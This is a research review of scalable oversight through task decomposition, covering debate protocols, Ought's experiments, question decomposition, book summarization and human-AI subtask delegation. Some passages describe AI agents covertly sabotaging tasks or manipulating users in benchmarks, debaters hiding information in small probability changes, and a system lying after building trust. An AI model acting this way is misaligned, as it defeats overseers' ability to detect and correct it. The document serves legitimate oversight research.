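*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the recursive splitting to avoid hidden flaws. One debater writes out an entire argument in steps that a person could judge. The other names one step as wrong, and a human judges only that step. An honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

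The method works if the full argument is short enough for the AI to produce and if a person who studied all of it carefully would reach the right verdict. Because human judgements vary, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also require the argument to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if no judgement's probability shifts by more than δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K × δ. The number of human judgements needed grows with K², so for an argument of T steps the method saves work only if K is well below √T.

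Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice excludes a study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them see the flaw. To check this precisely enough, the protocol as written needs 192 × (150K)² × log 100 human judgements per dispute, or about 20 million when K is 1. The theorem concerns how the number of judgements grows, so a constant number can still be large, though a practical version could presumably manage with far fewer.

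The length of the argument is the more basic obstacle. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may reach its answer by a fairly short computation whose human-readable version is far too long to write out. For example, a software agent would have to document how and why every piece of its code works. To avoid writing out the whole argument, the debaters have to split it as they go and explore only part of it, which brings back the risk of obfuscation.

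### Making the prover point to an error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting but changes who has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a probability and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If she can't find a wrong probability, Bob wins.

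In the RSA-2048 example, Bob could give each of Alice's two claims a probability of one half. Alice doesn't know where the factor lies either, so she can't show that he is wrong about either one. Bob no longer needs to locate the flaw, and his computation stays comparable to Alice's.

However, Bob can also defeat a correct but fragile argument by doubting many of its parts a little. To win when she is right, Alice needs at least one stable way of splitting the question into subclaims that she can solve. A split is stable if small changes in the probabilities of the individual subclaims don't greatly affect whether the original claim is true. In code review, she would need enough tests that her code still looked sound if Bob doubted any one of them.

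If every efficient split is unstable, the protocol rejects the true answer. It remains safe in that an honest Bob still wins on average against false claims. Three of the paper's authors, Chen, Li and Xun, found an error in the main theorem, and the July 2026 revision corrects the definition of stability. The earlier version used conditional probabilities, where each subclaim's probability depends on the others.

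### How fragile can an argument be?

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gave an exact measure of this fragility. It kept the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate but strengthened the guarantee. The new guarantee holds for each question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The earlier guarantee held only on average and required Bob to adapt to a strategy that Alice had already fixed.

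Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 published papers on a question support her claim, which would be a majority. If most of the papers don't support it, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and has about a one in four chance of catching an error, without knowing beforehand which ones are errors. If Alice says that 50 papers support her claim, being wrong about a single paper could overturn the majority, and a random check might have only a one in 50 chance of finding it.

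Li and colleagues borrow a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, which is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. Bob may reject any split whose ρ exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. After d levels, his chance is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, his chance is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions would catch a false claim 95% of the time, whereas the full tree, with 99 subclaims at each split, has 970,299 leaves.

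They also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which it can query but not look inside. In the depth-20 tree, if every claim depends on two subclaims that must both be true, ρ is 2 at each level, and Bob and the judge together may need on the order of 2²⁰ queries, or about a million. The saving from following one path then disappears unless Bob already knows where the flaw is.

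Some of these problems don't need a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) let a single untrusted AI system prove its answer to a weaker verifier, partly because they doubt that developers can count on having two equally able debaters, one of them truthful. One version requires that the result stay the same if a small fraction of the human answers change, which lets the verifier check only a sample. Another requires the source of the answers to have a particular algebraic form, which a database can have but human judgement has no obvious reason to. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for every computation that relies on black-box answers. For human judgement, both lines of work therefore require an argument with enough redundancy to survive some mistakes.

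### From the class to a working overseer

A debate can affect the judge in other ways even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that doubly-efficient debate tolerates small inaccuracies in Alice's probabilities. She can change each one slightly to convey information about something unrelated and still win. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even when every change is too small to dispute.

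A theorem about best strategies also does not show that a trained model will follow them. Li and colleagues argue that training should be more stable when honesty is the best strategy against every opponent, but their paper contains proofs and no training runs. Training could produce a model that falls short of the honest strategy and an opponent that lacks the skill to expose it.

The proofs also assume a usable decomposition. Li and colleagues assume that Alice can produce the subclaims efficiently and that all parties agree at the start on a rule for combining the answers. The essay sequence *Factored Cognition* first builds a mathematical model, then separately examines whether the human's task stays feasible as the problems get harder. For the transit plans, somebody would still have to find subquestions that people can answer and a way of combining the answers that still works when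 a few of them are wrong.

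## What happened when people and language models decomposed real tasks?

In real tasks, unlike puzzles, someone has to find the subquestions. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, began testing in 2018 whether people could do this. In a talk that year, Ought described a system that gives each person one question and perhaps 15 minutes to work on it. They can answer it or pass parts of it to other people, who see only the part they receive. The system isolates people deliberately, because an AI system that learns to reason by imitating them can learn only from what they write down. Ought's early experiments involved no machine learning. Owain Evans, who worked on them, wrote that the goal was to learn whether amplification, debate and related approaches are viable.

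### Programming in ten-minute turns

Programming was the most clearly defined of these tasks. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe a trial, run from September to November 2018, for which they recruited 103 volunteer programmers. The players worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems that checks answers automatically. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed the code and notes to someone who had not seen any of the earlier work. Nobody told the players how to split a puzzle. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve a puzzle.

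The players started 40 puzzles and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, so a single programmer might well have solved more in the same time. However, the time was spread unevenly, 15 of the puzzles had five players or fewer, and there was no comparison group of people working alone. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient on puzzles like these, and that practice might have helped.

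Much of the difficulty came from catching up on earlier players' work. One player recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read them. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job that required no understanding of the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Debugging was harder to hand over because it usually requires knowing both what the code is for and how it works. The longest relay, with 41 players, failed at least partly because one line of code still contained a mistake at the end.

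The relay tested factored cognition only loosely, because players worked one after another and could read the whole problem. Ought's later software, Mosaic, showed each person only one subquestion.

### Trivia questions split by a model

Some questions split into obvious parts. To find out whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members, one can look up each band and compare the two numbers. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had a language model write the subquestions, answer them and combine the results. The model shared its base with Anthropic's Claude 1.3. They tested it on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets. Two of these, HotpotQA and StrategyQA, suit step-by-step reasoning, and the others cover elementary science and common misconceptions.

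The researchers were mainly interested in faithfulness, meaning whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. An overseer who checks the reasoning learns little if the model would have given the same answer regardless of that reasoning. One test inserts a mistake into the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. Another adds a misleading cue to the question, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, and measures how far accuracy falls.

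| How the model answered | Accuracy | Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | Change in accuracy with a misleading cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, after seeing example questions and answers | 79.7% | – | −10.5 points |
| Step by step in one text (chain of thought) | 86.0% | 9.6% | −11.3 points |
| With subquestions, all in one text | 85.6% | 28.7% | −16.0 points |
| With each subquestion in a separate context | 81.8% | 33.6% | −3.6 points |

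Writing out subquestions made the model's answer depend more on its stated reasoning, but only answering them in separate contexts protected against misleading cues. In a separate context, the model doesn't see the original question, so a cue in that question can't affect a subanswer unless the subquestion repeats the cue. The model could still ignore inconvenient subanswers when it combined them.

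Answering subquestions in separate contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with chain of thought. Compared with answering directly, it raised accuracy by 6 points on HotpotQA and 4 on StrategyQA, but by less than 1 point on questions about common misconceptions, and it lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on elementary science questions. The model also had to learn to write subquestions that made sense on their own. It sometimes failed, which is partly why Radhakrishnan and colleagues revised their example prompts.

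### Summarizing whole books

A program can also split a novel simply by cutting the text into sections. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) did this in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* to train GPT-3 to summarize whole books. The training books averaged more than 100,000 words, but the model could process only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. It summarized each section, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. Its input also included as many of the preceding summaries as would fit, to give each section some context.

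The splitting was mechanical, but summarizing and recombining required judgement, which human labellers provided. They wrote example summaries and chose the better of two that the model had written. At every level, they compared a summary only with the text the model had been given, either a passage of the book or a set of lower-level summaries. Wu and colleagues estimate that feedback from people who had read the entire book would cost more than 50 times as much per example.

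For the final test, two paid labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 in full, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, scores that the labellers' own summaries also sometimes received. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones, and they often read like a list of events.

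Whole-book summaries also scored well below the summaries at any single level, because mistakes made lower down carried through to the top. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. The chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he was asking for "her hand in marriage". A labeller judging the next level up would have had little reason to object to a summary that repeated the proposal, since it would match the text it was based on. Someone could trace the claim back through the tree to the original passage, but they would first have to suspect that it was wrong.

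Wu and colleagues thought that a model which learned where to split might avoid some of these errors. They were less hopeful about themes that build gradually, such as growing resentment between two characters. Each hint may be too small to include in a chapter summary, even if the hints together form the book's main subject.

Training on the higher levels was also difficult. A model trained only to summarize the first group of sections in each book and combine those summaries did about as well as one trained on the whole tree.

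### Judging arguments about film reviews

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested whether people who had not read a film review could judge claims about it by each checking one step of an argument. Finding evidence for such a claim can take more judgement than dividing a text into parts, even though film reviews are much shorter than novels.

An Ought employee read a review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be either true or false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The employee argued for the claim either way, using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to rebut each step. At least four participants judged each step without seeing the other steps. Some assessed whether the quotations supported a subclaim, and others assessed whether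 the subclaims, if true, supported the main claim. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

Participants who saw only the main claim did no better than chance, guessing correctly on 20 of 51. With two-level arguments, the method classified 34 of 49 claims correctly, or 69%. It accepted only one of the 25 false claims but also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. With quotations but no subclaims, accuracy was 65%, so the experiment doesn't show that adding subclaims helped.

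Even these figures are probably too high. Ought chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the data, and accuracy on the two-level arguments dropped to 55% under another rule it tried. The employees had also been told to write claims that suited two-level arguments. The method also took a lot of work, since the 49 two-level arguments needed 1,552 judgements, or about 32 each, while one person could have read the review in a few minutes.

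In many of the failures, the necessary context was spread across the review. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which made the claim plausible. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, one of whom had graduated from college, but the evidence for that was scattered over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal could quote only about 200 characters.

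Participants also missed gaps in the arguments. Another claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but he was excited about its artistic approach to history, not its politics. The expert writing the rebuttal could only quote from the review, so they could not explain that the argument lacked evidence linking his excitement to the film's politics. Ought suggested letting rebuttals include explanations and using larger trees with simpler steps, but had not yet tested either.

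### Sharing the subtasks between a model and people

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested one method of decomposition, which they call subtask delegation, on tasks ranging from fact-finding to detecting deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini splits a question into subtasks, answers each one and reports its confidence from 0 to 1. People must answer any subtask where its confidence is below 0.8, and can correct its other answers. GPT-5-mini then combines all the answers into a final one. On average, it produced about nine subtasks per question and sent one in five to people.

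The participants were laypeople from an online panel, and most lacked the expert knowledge that some questions required. Xu and colleagues compared the participants' results with those of the model alone and those of people who answered whole questions without the study's assistance. The second comparison group, called "unaided" below, could still search the web.

The full collection contains 1,886 questions, but Xu and colleagues tried delegation only on the 191 where GPT-5-mini was least confident. They used 69 of these to set the rules for choosing between human and AI answers, and the other 122 for the test. The table converts their percentages into numbers of correct answers. Each human result is based on a majority vote.

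| Dataset | Task | Questions | Unaided people | GPT-5-mini alone | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | Find facts, often several in a chain | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| QuALITY | Answer questions about long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard specialist questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| BIG-Bench | Solve logic and language puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
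| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Hidden Agenda | Detect a tutor covertly manipulating a user | 7 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| SHADE-Arena | Detect an AI agent sabotaging its task | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Web of Lies | Detect an assistant promoting false answers | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| All | | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

Delegation scored 10 percentage points higher than unaided people on FACTS Search, 25 points higher on QuALITY and 18 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam. These estimates are very imprecise because each benchmark had so few questions, and the gains amount to two, four and two extra correct answers. Over all 122 questions, delegation did worse than either people or the model working alone.

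FACTS Search is the best example of the method working as intended. One question asked for a politician who joined a BBC council in the same year as two other events. Each fact can be looked up separately, and it is obvious how to combine the answers. GPT-5-mini detected its own uncertainty about many of these facts and sent almost half of the subtasks to people, who could search for them.

On QuALITY, the model sent people only 0.5% of the subtasks, so they contributed almost nothing, and delegation scored the same as GPT-5-mini alone. The 25-point gain over unaided people therefore mostly reflects the model's ability to find the relevant passage in a long story, and isn't evidence that people were supervising it effectively.

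The two correct answers on Humanity's Last Exam were about a note in a Scarlatti sonata and angles used to describe textile permeability. Xu and colleagues think the subtasks gave people a place to start searching on topics they knew nothing about.

On GPQA Diamond, the number of correct answers fell from six unaided to one with delegation. The one answered correctly was a chemistry question in which the reactions happened one after another, so each could be a subtask. Most of the other questions required weighing several expert considerations at once. On some of them, GPT-5-mini was at least 90% confident in every subtask and asked for no help, but gave the wrong final answer. The size of the drop is also uncertain because the correct option always came first in this dataset, and people chose the first option more often here than elsewhere, which may have inflated the unaided score.

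On some BIG-Bench puzzles, the model included no subtask for the hard part, which was working out which combination of the characters' statements could be true. It translated each statement into formal logic with full confidence, but left the hard part to the final step, where people had no input.

Xu and colleagues also tested a more realistic arrangement, in which delegation supplies an answer only for low-confidence questions and a rule decides whether to use it. This arrangement scored 69.2% on the full test set of 952 questions, compared with 68.9% for GPT-5-mini alone. The study was far too small to detect a difference of that size.

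### How the deception question disappeared

The task in the deception datasets was to judge whether an AI assistant's behaviour was suspicious. GPT-5-mini alone answered 14 of the 17 test items correctly and unaided people answered nine, but with delegation every answer was wrong. The paper's introduction describes this as a gain of zero points. Its detailed results show that accuracy fell to zero, which was 57 points below the unaided score on Hidden Agenda, 17 points below on SHADE-Arena and 100 points below on Web of Lies.

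Xu and colleagues found the cause by reading the subtasks. In one Hidden Agenda conversation, an AI tutor discussed gardening while secretly trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split this into ten subtasks on gardening topics such as weed removal, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. None covered what the tutor was trying to do. In a SHADE-Arena case, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorized account. The model produced 14 subtasks on topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered them all with high confidence, and sent none to people.

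The subtasks covered the topic of each conversation but left out the question about the assistant's behaviour. Every answer about gardening could be correct without showing whether the tutor was trustworthy. Participants could see the original question on their screen, but none of the subtasks required them to answer it.

The Web of Lies splits came closer because they included a check of the false claim the assistant was promoting. But the subtasks given to people were about sources and alternative motives, not directly about whether the assistant was being deceptive.

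Sending people the subtasks the model is least confident about could not correct this. GPT-5-mini may have had good reason to be confident about weeds. When it judged whole conversations, it was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right across all 306 deception transcripts, so no confidence threshold could have picked out the cases that needed a person.

Seventeen items are too few to estimate how often delegation fails on deception, but bad luck is unlikely to explain why all 17 failed. Someone flipping a coin would get all 17 wrong about once in 131,000 attempts. However, all 17 items were split using the same instructions, so the failures may reflect a single design fault that better instructions could fix.

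This fault is important because people had the most to add on deception. In the full test set, unaided people correctly answered 85 questions that GPT-5-mini got wrong. A third of these came from the deception datasets, which made up only a fifth of the test set. In Hidden Agenda, people tended to notice social manipulation that the model missed, such as an assistant steering a conversation towards getting a researcher's email address, while the model was better at spotting suspicious links.

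Xu and colleagues suggest having a classifier identify the type of task first, so that the model can receive suitable instructions for splitting it. For deception, each subtask could be to check whether the assistant's behaviour in one part of the conversation matches its stated goal. They also suggest leaving the conversation whole and highlighting suspicious passages for a person to read. They have not tested these ideas. The classifier would also have to recognize that deception is the issue before anyone has examined the conversation. This is easier in an experiment, where every item comes with the question to be answered.

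## Which tasks resist decomposition, and why?

GPT-5-mini might have succeeded on deception with better instructions, so its failures don't show that the task can't be decomposed. Anyone who claims that a task resists decomposition has to explain why other splits would fail too.

### The case for splitting real tasks

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification only on puzzles, but they argue that it should also work on real tasks. Human organizations often outperform individuals, and copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than people. The copies can work one after another, have no conflicting interests, and only need to provide some help. They concede that solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole, but the finished model can learn its own shortcuts.

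The "help at all" standard is harder to meet than it sounds, because amplification has to keep helping as the model improves. If every round of amplification raises performance by 10%, performance doubles in a little over seven rounds. But if the first round adds 10% and each later gain is half the one before, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

The comparison with organizations also has limits. Companies and universities employ people who spend years learning one subject, so their success doesn't show what short-lived workers with a narrow view could do. Copies of one model don't compete with each other, but they tend to make the same mistakes.

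For decomposition to support oversight of a real task, four things have to be true:

1. Workers with little time and context can do the thinking, using what others have written down.
2. Someone can name useful subquestions before knowing the answer.
3. The overseer can judge the parts more reliably than the whole.
4. Someone can combine the subanswers without introducing serious errors.

### Expertise that nobody can write down

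Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes two ways to get more thinking out of workers who each have little time. In recursion, a worker passes subquestions to other workers. In iteration, each worker receives the problem, the previous partial answer and the number of turns left, then leaves notes for the next. Iteration allows very long chains of thought, as long as each worker can read and write the notes in the time available. In Ought's programming relay, players sometimes spent their whole turn reading the notes.

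In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a test case for this limit. His hypothetical workers live for one day, start out knowing arithmetic, and can understand algebra by evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks.

The method uses information about how the slope of the network's error changes as its settings change. It does this without writing out the full table of these changes, which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million settings. Yudkowsky chose it because it has no simple everyday metaphor. Acceleration gives people some idea of a second derivative, but he doubts that any metaphor would let someone without calculus design a system that uses the method. Notes from earlier workers don't help if they take more than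 a day to understand.

The workers could still produce the invention by following rules they didn't understand. Yudkowsky compares this to philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who speaks only English follows instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols. The room as a whole might understand Chinese, but the person inside couldn't use that understanding to order the food they like. Likewise, the workers' good intentions wouldn't guide the system if none of them knew what it was doing, because nobody could tell whether it was using the new method for good or for harm.

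In his replies, which appear alongside the challenge, Christiano agrees that well-intentioned parts can add up to a harmful whole, but argues that this happens only when particular optimization pressures cause it. He plans to start with weak agents free of such pressures and combine them without adding any. He also agrees that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an unlimited time, but he expects that people, even with only a short time each, would eventually reach good enough answers.

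Yudkowsky doubts that thinking for longer always leads to better answers. He imagines a network that plays slightly better Go when it runs for longer. A developer trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first would reach after 100 steps, runs it further, and repeats the process. If the original network stops improving at some point, the later versions stop there too, because nothing outside them measures whether they are getting better at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo avoided this problem because every game ended in a win or a loss, but amplification has no such score on the tasks it is meant for.

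Christiano describes this as a disagreement about "the decomposability of cognitive work" and proposes to settle it with experiments on simple tasks where the two of them expect different results. Ought's relay later that year was too small and too different from the proposal to settle the disagreement.

In 2019, Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* used a real person to raise a similar problem. HCH is the idealized tree of people consulting copies of themselves. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, many of which came to him in flashes of insight that he couldn't explain. Mathematicians have since proved almost all of the results. Zhu accepts that explicit reasoning can verify such results, but sees no reason to think it could have produced them.

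Decomposing a task can produce the correct answer without bringing anyone closer to the insight behind a general solution, as in a puzzle that Ramanujan solved. On a street with houses numbered 1 to n, the house numbers on one side of house x add up to the same total as those on the other side. The task is to find n and x if the street has between 50 and 500 houses. Some algebra reduces the condition to x² = n(n + 1)/2. A manager could then give each of 451 workers one value of n to test, and the worker with n = 288 would find that x is 204. Ramanujan instead gave a continued fraction that solves the whole class of problems, including the street with 8 houses (x = 6) and the one with 49 (x = 35).

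An overseer may not need the insight if an AI system supplies the answer and people can verify it. But Zhu also asks whether the tree could know everything relevant that a Ramanujan-like AI knows, so that the AI couldn't mislead it. A commenter guesses that the tree would have to reverse-engineer the AI, and that this could take far more computation than the AI itself uses. Another commenter suggests a weaker version, which treats reasoning as a problem if the overseer can't understand it within a set multiple of the computation used to produce it. That would be safer, but it would reject most of what makes such a system valuable.

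The overseer can also rely on a track record. People can answer the subquestion of whether the system's hunches have usually turned out to be true, and a few thousand hunches later confirmed by proof would be strong evidence. But the record provides little evidence about kinds of claims that nobody has been able to check, and a system could answer honestly for years in order to be trusted when it lies. Unexplained expertise is therefore much easier to oversee in mathematics than in transit planning, where it might take ten years to find out whether a planner's hunch about passenger numbers was right.

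### Problems that need a new concept

Some questions are hard to split because the useful subquestions depend on an idea that nobody has had yet. Bowkis and colleagues use the luminiferous aether as an example of flawed expert judgement, but it also illustrates this difficulty. A physicist in 1880 might have split the question of how light crosses empty space into what the aether is made of, how stiff it is, and how fast the Earth moves through it. These subquestions all assume that the aether exists, and they leave out whether two observers in relative motion would agree on the time, a question that turned out to matter more.

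A poor split can still produce the evidence that leads to a better one, as long as someone notices that a result doesn't fit and is free to change the questions. Michelson and Morley set out to detect the Earth's motion through the aether, a subquestion that falsely assumed the aether existed, and their result didn't match what they expected. Strictly isolating workers makes this kind of correction less likely. A worker who receives only "How fast does the Earth move through the aether?" might report that the speed is too small to measure, and whoever combines the answers would have no reason to look further.

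Christiano and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently capable model could take over identifying useful subquestions. But choosing the subquestions may be as hard as answering the original question, and GPT-5-mini left the hard part of some logic puzzles out of its subtasks.

Debate is more promising because a capable system can propose the new concept and the overseer only has to understand it. Physics students learn special relativity in a few weeks, although physicists took decades to develop it. But the overseer must still be able to learn the concept, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that aligning very advanced AI may depend on concepts unlike any that people use, or on patterns learned from more data than anyone could read.

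### Parts that still need judgement

Bowkis and colleagues give an example of a fuzzy question that remains after a task is split. The task is to estimate whether a new AI model is scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. A judge has to decide how relevant an experiment on a different model is, when that model was built to display the bad behaviour. Experts could reasonably disagree about this, and if the judge gives the experiment too much weight, any safety assessment that relies on it may be wrong.

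Work that looks like routine engineering involves similar decisions. An AI agent that tests another model has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to set up the test, and how to interpret what the model does. The agent may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file `scheming_test.py`, which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A reviewer checking the code for ordinary bugs might not think to look at the file name.

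Amplification and debate assume that one person can give a clear and correct judgement on each part. Bowkis and colleagues think decomposition can help even without such judgements, if each part is easier to judge than the whole. They leave open how often alignment research meets that condition.

However, splitting a task into easier parts can make the overall judgement worse. Suppose a reviewer judges the whole task correctly 70% of the time, and each of five parts correctly 90% of the time. If the conclusion depends on getting all five right, it will be correct only 59% of the time. To do better than judging the whole directly, the reviewer would need to be right on each part more than 93% of the time. If any three correct judgements out of five are enough, the conclusion will be correct 99% of the time. Whether decomposition helps therefore depends on how much redundancy the argument has,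 as well as how easy the parts are.

These calculations assume the errors are independent. If the reviewer misunderstands something that affects all five parts, the redundancy gives no protection. Developers can try to improve the judgements by selecting and training reviewers, or by requiring AI agents to point out their most important decisions. They could also use structured deliberation such as the Delphi method, which organizes how a panel of experts reaches a view. Bowkis and colleagues expect these measures won't be enough, because human judgement has basic limits.

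### Evidence that rests on a shared assumption

Even if every part of a safety assessment has a sound answer, someone still has to combine the answers. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight protocols have no good way to do this when the answers are uncertain and related to one another.

They give the example of ten research papers that each provide evidence that a model isn't scheming. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds, and each paper alone would double the odds that the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds rise to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rest on one shared assumption and amount to the same finding, the odds are only 2 to 1, and the chance of scheming is about 33%. The reviewer could miss this dependence even if every paper is correct.

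Most real cases fall between these extremes. Suppose that after reading all ten papers the reviewer is 90% sure of the shared assumption. If it holds, the papers count as independent evidence, and if it fails, they are worthless and the odds return to even. The chance of scheming is then

0.9 × 1/1,025 + 0.1 × 1/2 ≈ 5%.

Another hundred papers that rely on the same assumption would leave the risk at about 5%, because nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance that the assumption is false. If research on the assumption itself raised the reviewer's confidence in it to 99%, the risk would fall to about 0.6%.

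The reviewer may not know what the papers share. Papers can share a theory of why AI models behave as they do, as in the example from Bowkis and colleagues, but also a method, reviewers with the same biases, or AI authors with the same training. Checking the papers in pairs can miss dependencies that only show up among three or more. Similarly, if two people each flip a coin, seeing one result doesn't help you guess whether the coins match, but seeing both settles it. Dependencies can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once.

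Independent workers make this problem harder to see. In the transit comparison, separate analysts might estimate passenger numbers, fare income and road congestion, all using the same population forecast. Each estimate could look reasonable, and no analyst would know that the others had used the same forecast.

The amplification puzzles used a fixed rule to combine the answers to subquestions, and debate as first proposed breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument. Some newer debate protocols allow for uncertain subclaims, but Li and colleagues' version still assumes everyone agrees at the start on a rule for combining them. Agreeing on that rule is the difficult part of a safety assessment.

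One possible remedy, proposed by safety analysts in engineering, is to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other in a Bayesian belief network, but a network can only include dependencies that someone has thought of. Relying on fewer papers would also simplify the task, but if an AI agent picks them, the reviewer has to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues therefore propose having an agent write a few new papers that capture the findings of a large body of work. A second agent would then try to predict the original papers' conclusions from the new ones alone, and its success would measure how much the new papers had preserved. The proposal is still untested, and although it would leave people with less to check, a shared false assumption could pass into the new papers.

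### Ruling out answers without splitting the task

An overseer can sometimes use partial expertise without dividing the question. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) starts from the observation that a specialist who can't solve a problem may still be able to rule out an answer. For example, a cardiologist might not know what is wrong with a patient but be confident that it isn't heart disease.

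The researchers' method applies to multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to one specialist's field. For every question, they pick a specialist at random and ask only whether the answer is the option in that person's field. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, while a "no" gives a complementary label, which rules out one option.

These labels can measure an AI system's accuracy even if nobody knows most of the answers. Suppose there are K options. When the system is right, its answer is never the one that the specialist rules out. When it is wrong, its answer is the ruled-out option once in every K − 1 cases on average. If q is the share of questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out option, its accuracy A is therefore

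A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time has an accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. A system that guesses at random avoids it 75% of the time, and the formula correctly gives 25%.

Each complementary label carries less information than a correct answer, so the method needs more of them. Matching the precision of 100 correct answers takes 100 × (1 + (K − 2)/A) complementary labels, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. That is about 390 labels for four options and 70% accuracy, but 7,100 for sixteen options and 20% accuracy.

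The labels can also be used to train a model, by penalizing it for giving probability to an option that a specialist has ruled out. One label provides little information, but over many similar cases the correct answer is the only one that specialists never rule out. Earlier work by Ishida and others corrects the training penalty so that on average it equals the penalty that the true answers would give, and the accuracy formula is a special case of this correction.

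Yin and colleagues generated the labels from the known answers to existing benchmarks instead of asking specialists. The benchmarks included graduate-level science questions, medical abstracts sorted by type of disease, and Japanese financial reports sorted by industry. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, they sampled 300 complementary labels in each of three runs. The average estimate of the model's accuracy was 77.0%, close to the 78.0% it scored on the full set of answers. But the standard deviation between runs was 12.5 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points when they used 300 correct answers. Combining both kinds of label gave more stable results.

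In the training experiment, the signal guided a search rather than adjusting a model's weights. Two existing programs, ADAS and AFlow, generated and revised workflows, which specify how a system prompts a language model and uses its responses. Yin and colleagues scored the workflows using complementary labels. On science, mathematics and medical questions, the search found workflows that outperformed seven designed by hand. The researchers tried two ways of calculating the score and reported whichever did better, which favours their method somewhat.

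Real specialists would also make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. If specialists wrongly rejected the correct answer in 10% of the cases where it lies in their own field, a system that is 70% accurate on four-option questions would appear about 64% accurate. Yin and colleagues point to existing techniques for noisy and biased labels, and others for cases where a specialist rules out several options, but they haven't tested them here.

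The method also needs a list of options that includes the right answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems could take this form, such as finding a software fault by asking each component's engineers whether the fault is in their component. The transit comparison fits less well because each design involves engineering, finance and the needs of different passengers, so no single specialist can rule one out, except perhaps by finding a fatal flaw.

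### Comparing eight tasks

The table rates eight tasks against the four requirements for decomposition. The ratings are the author's assessment, not experimental results. They assume the overseer is a capable person without an answer key.

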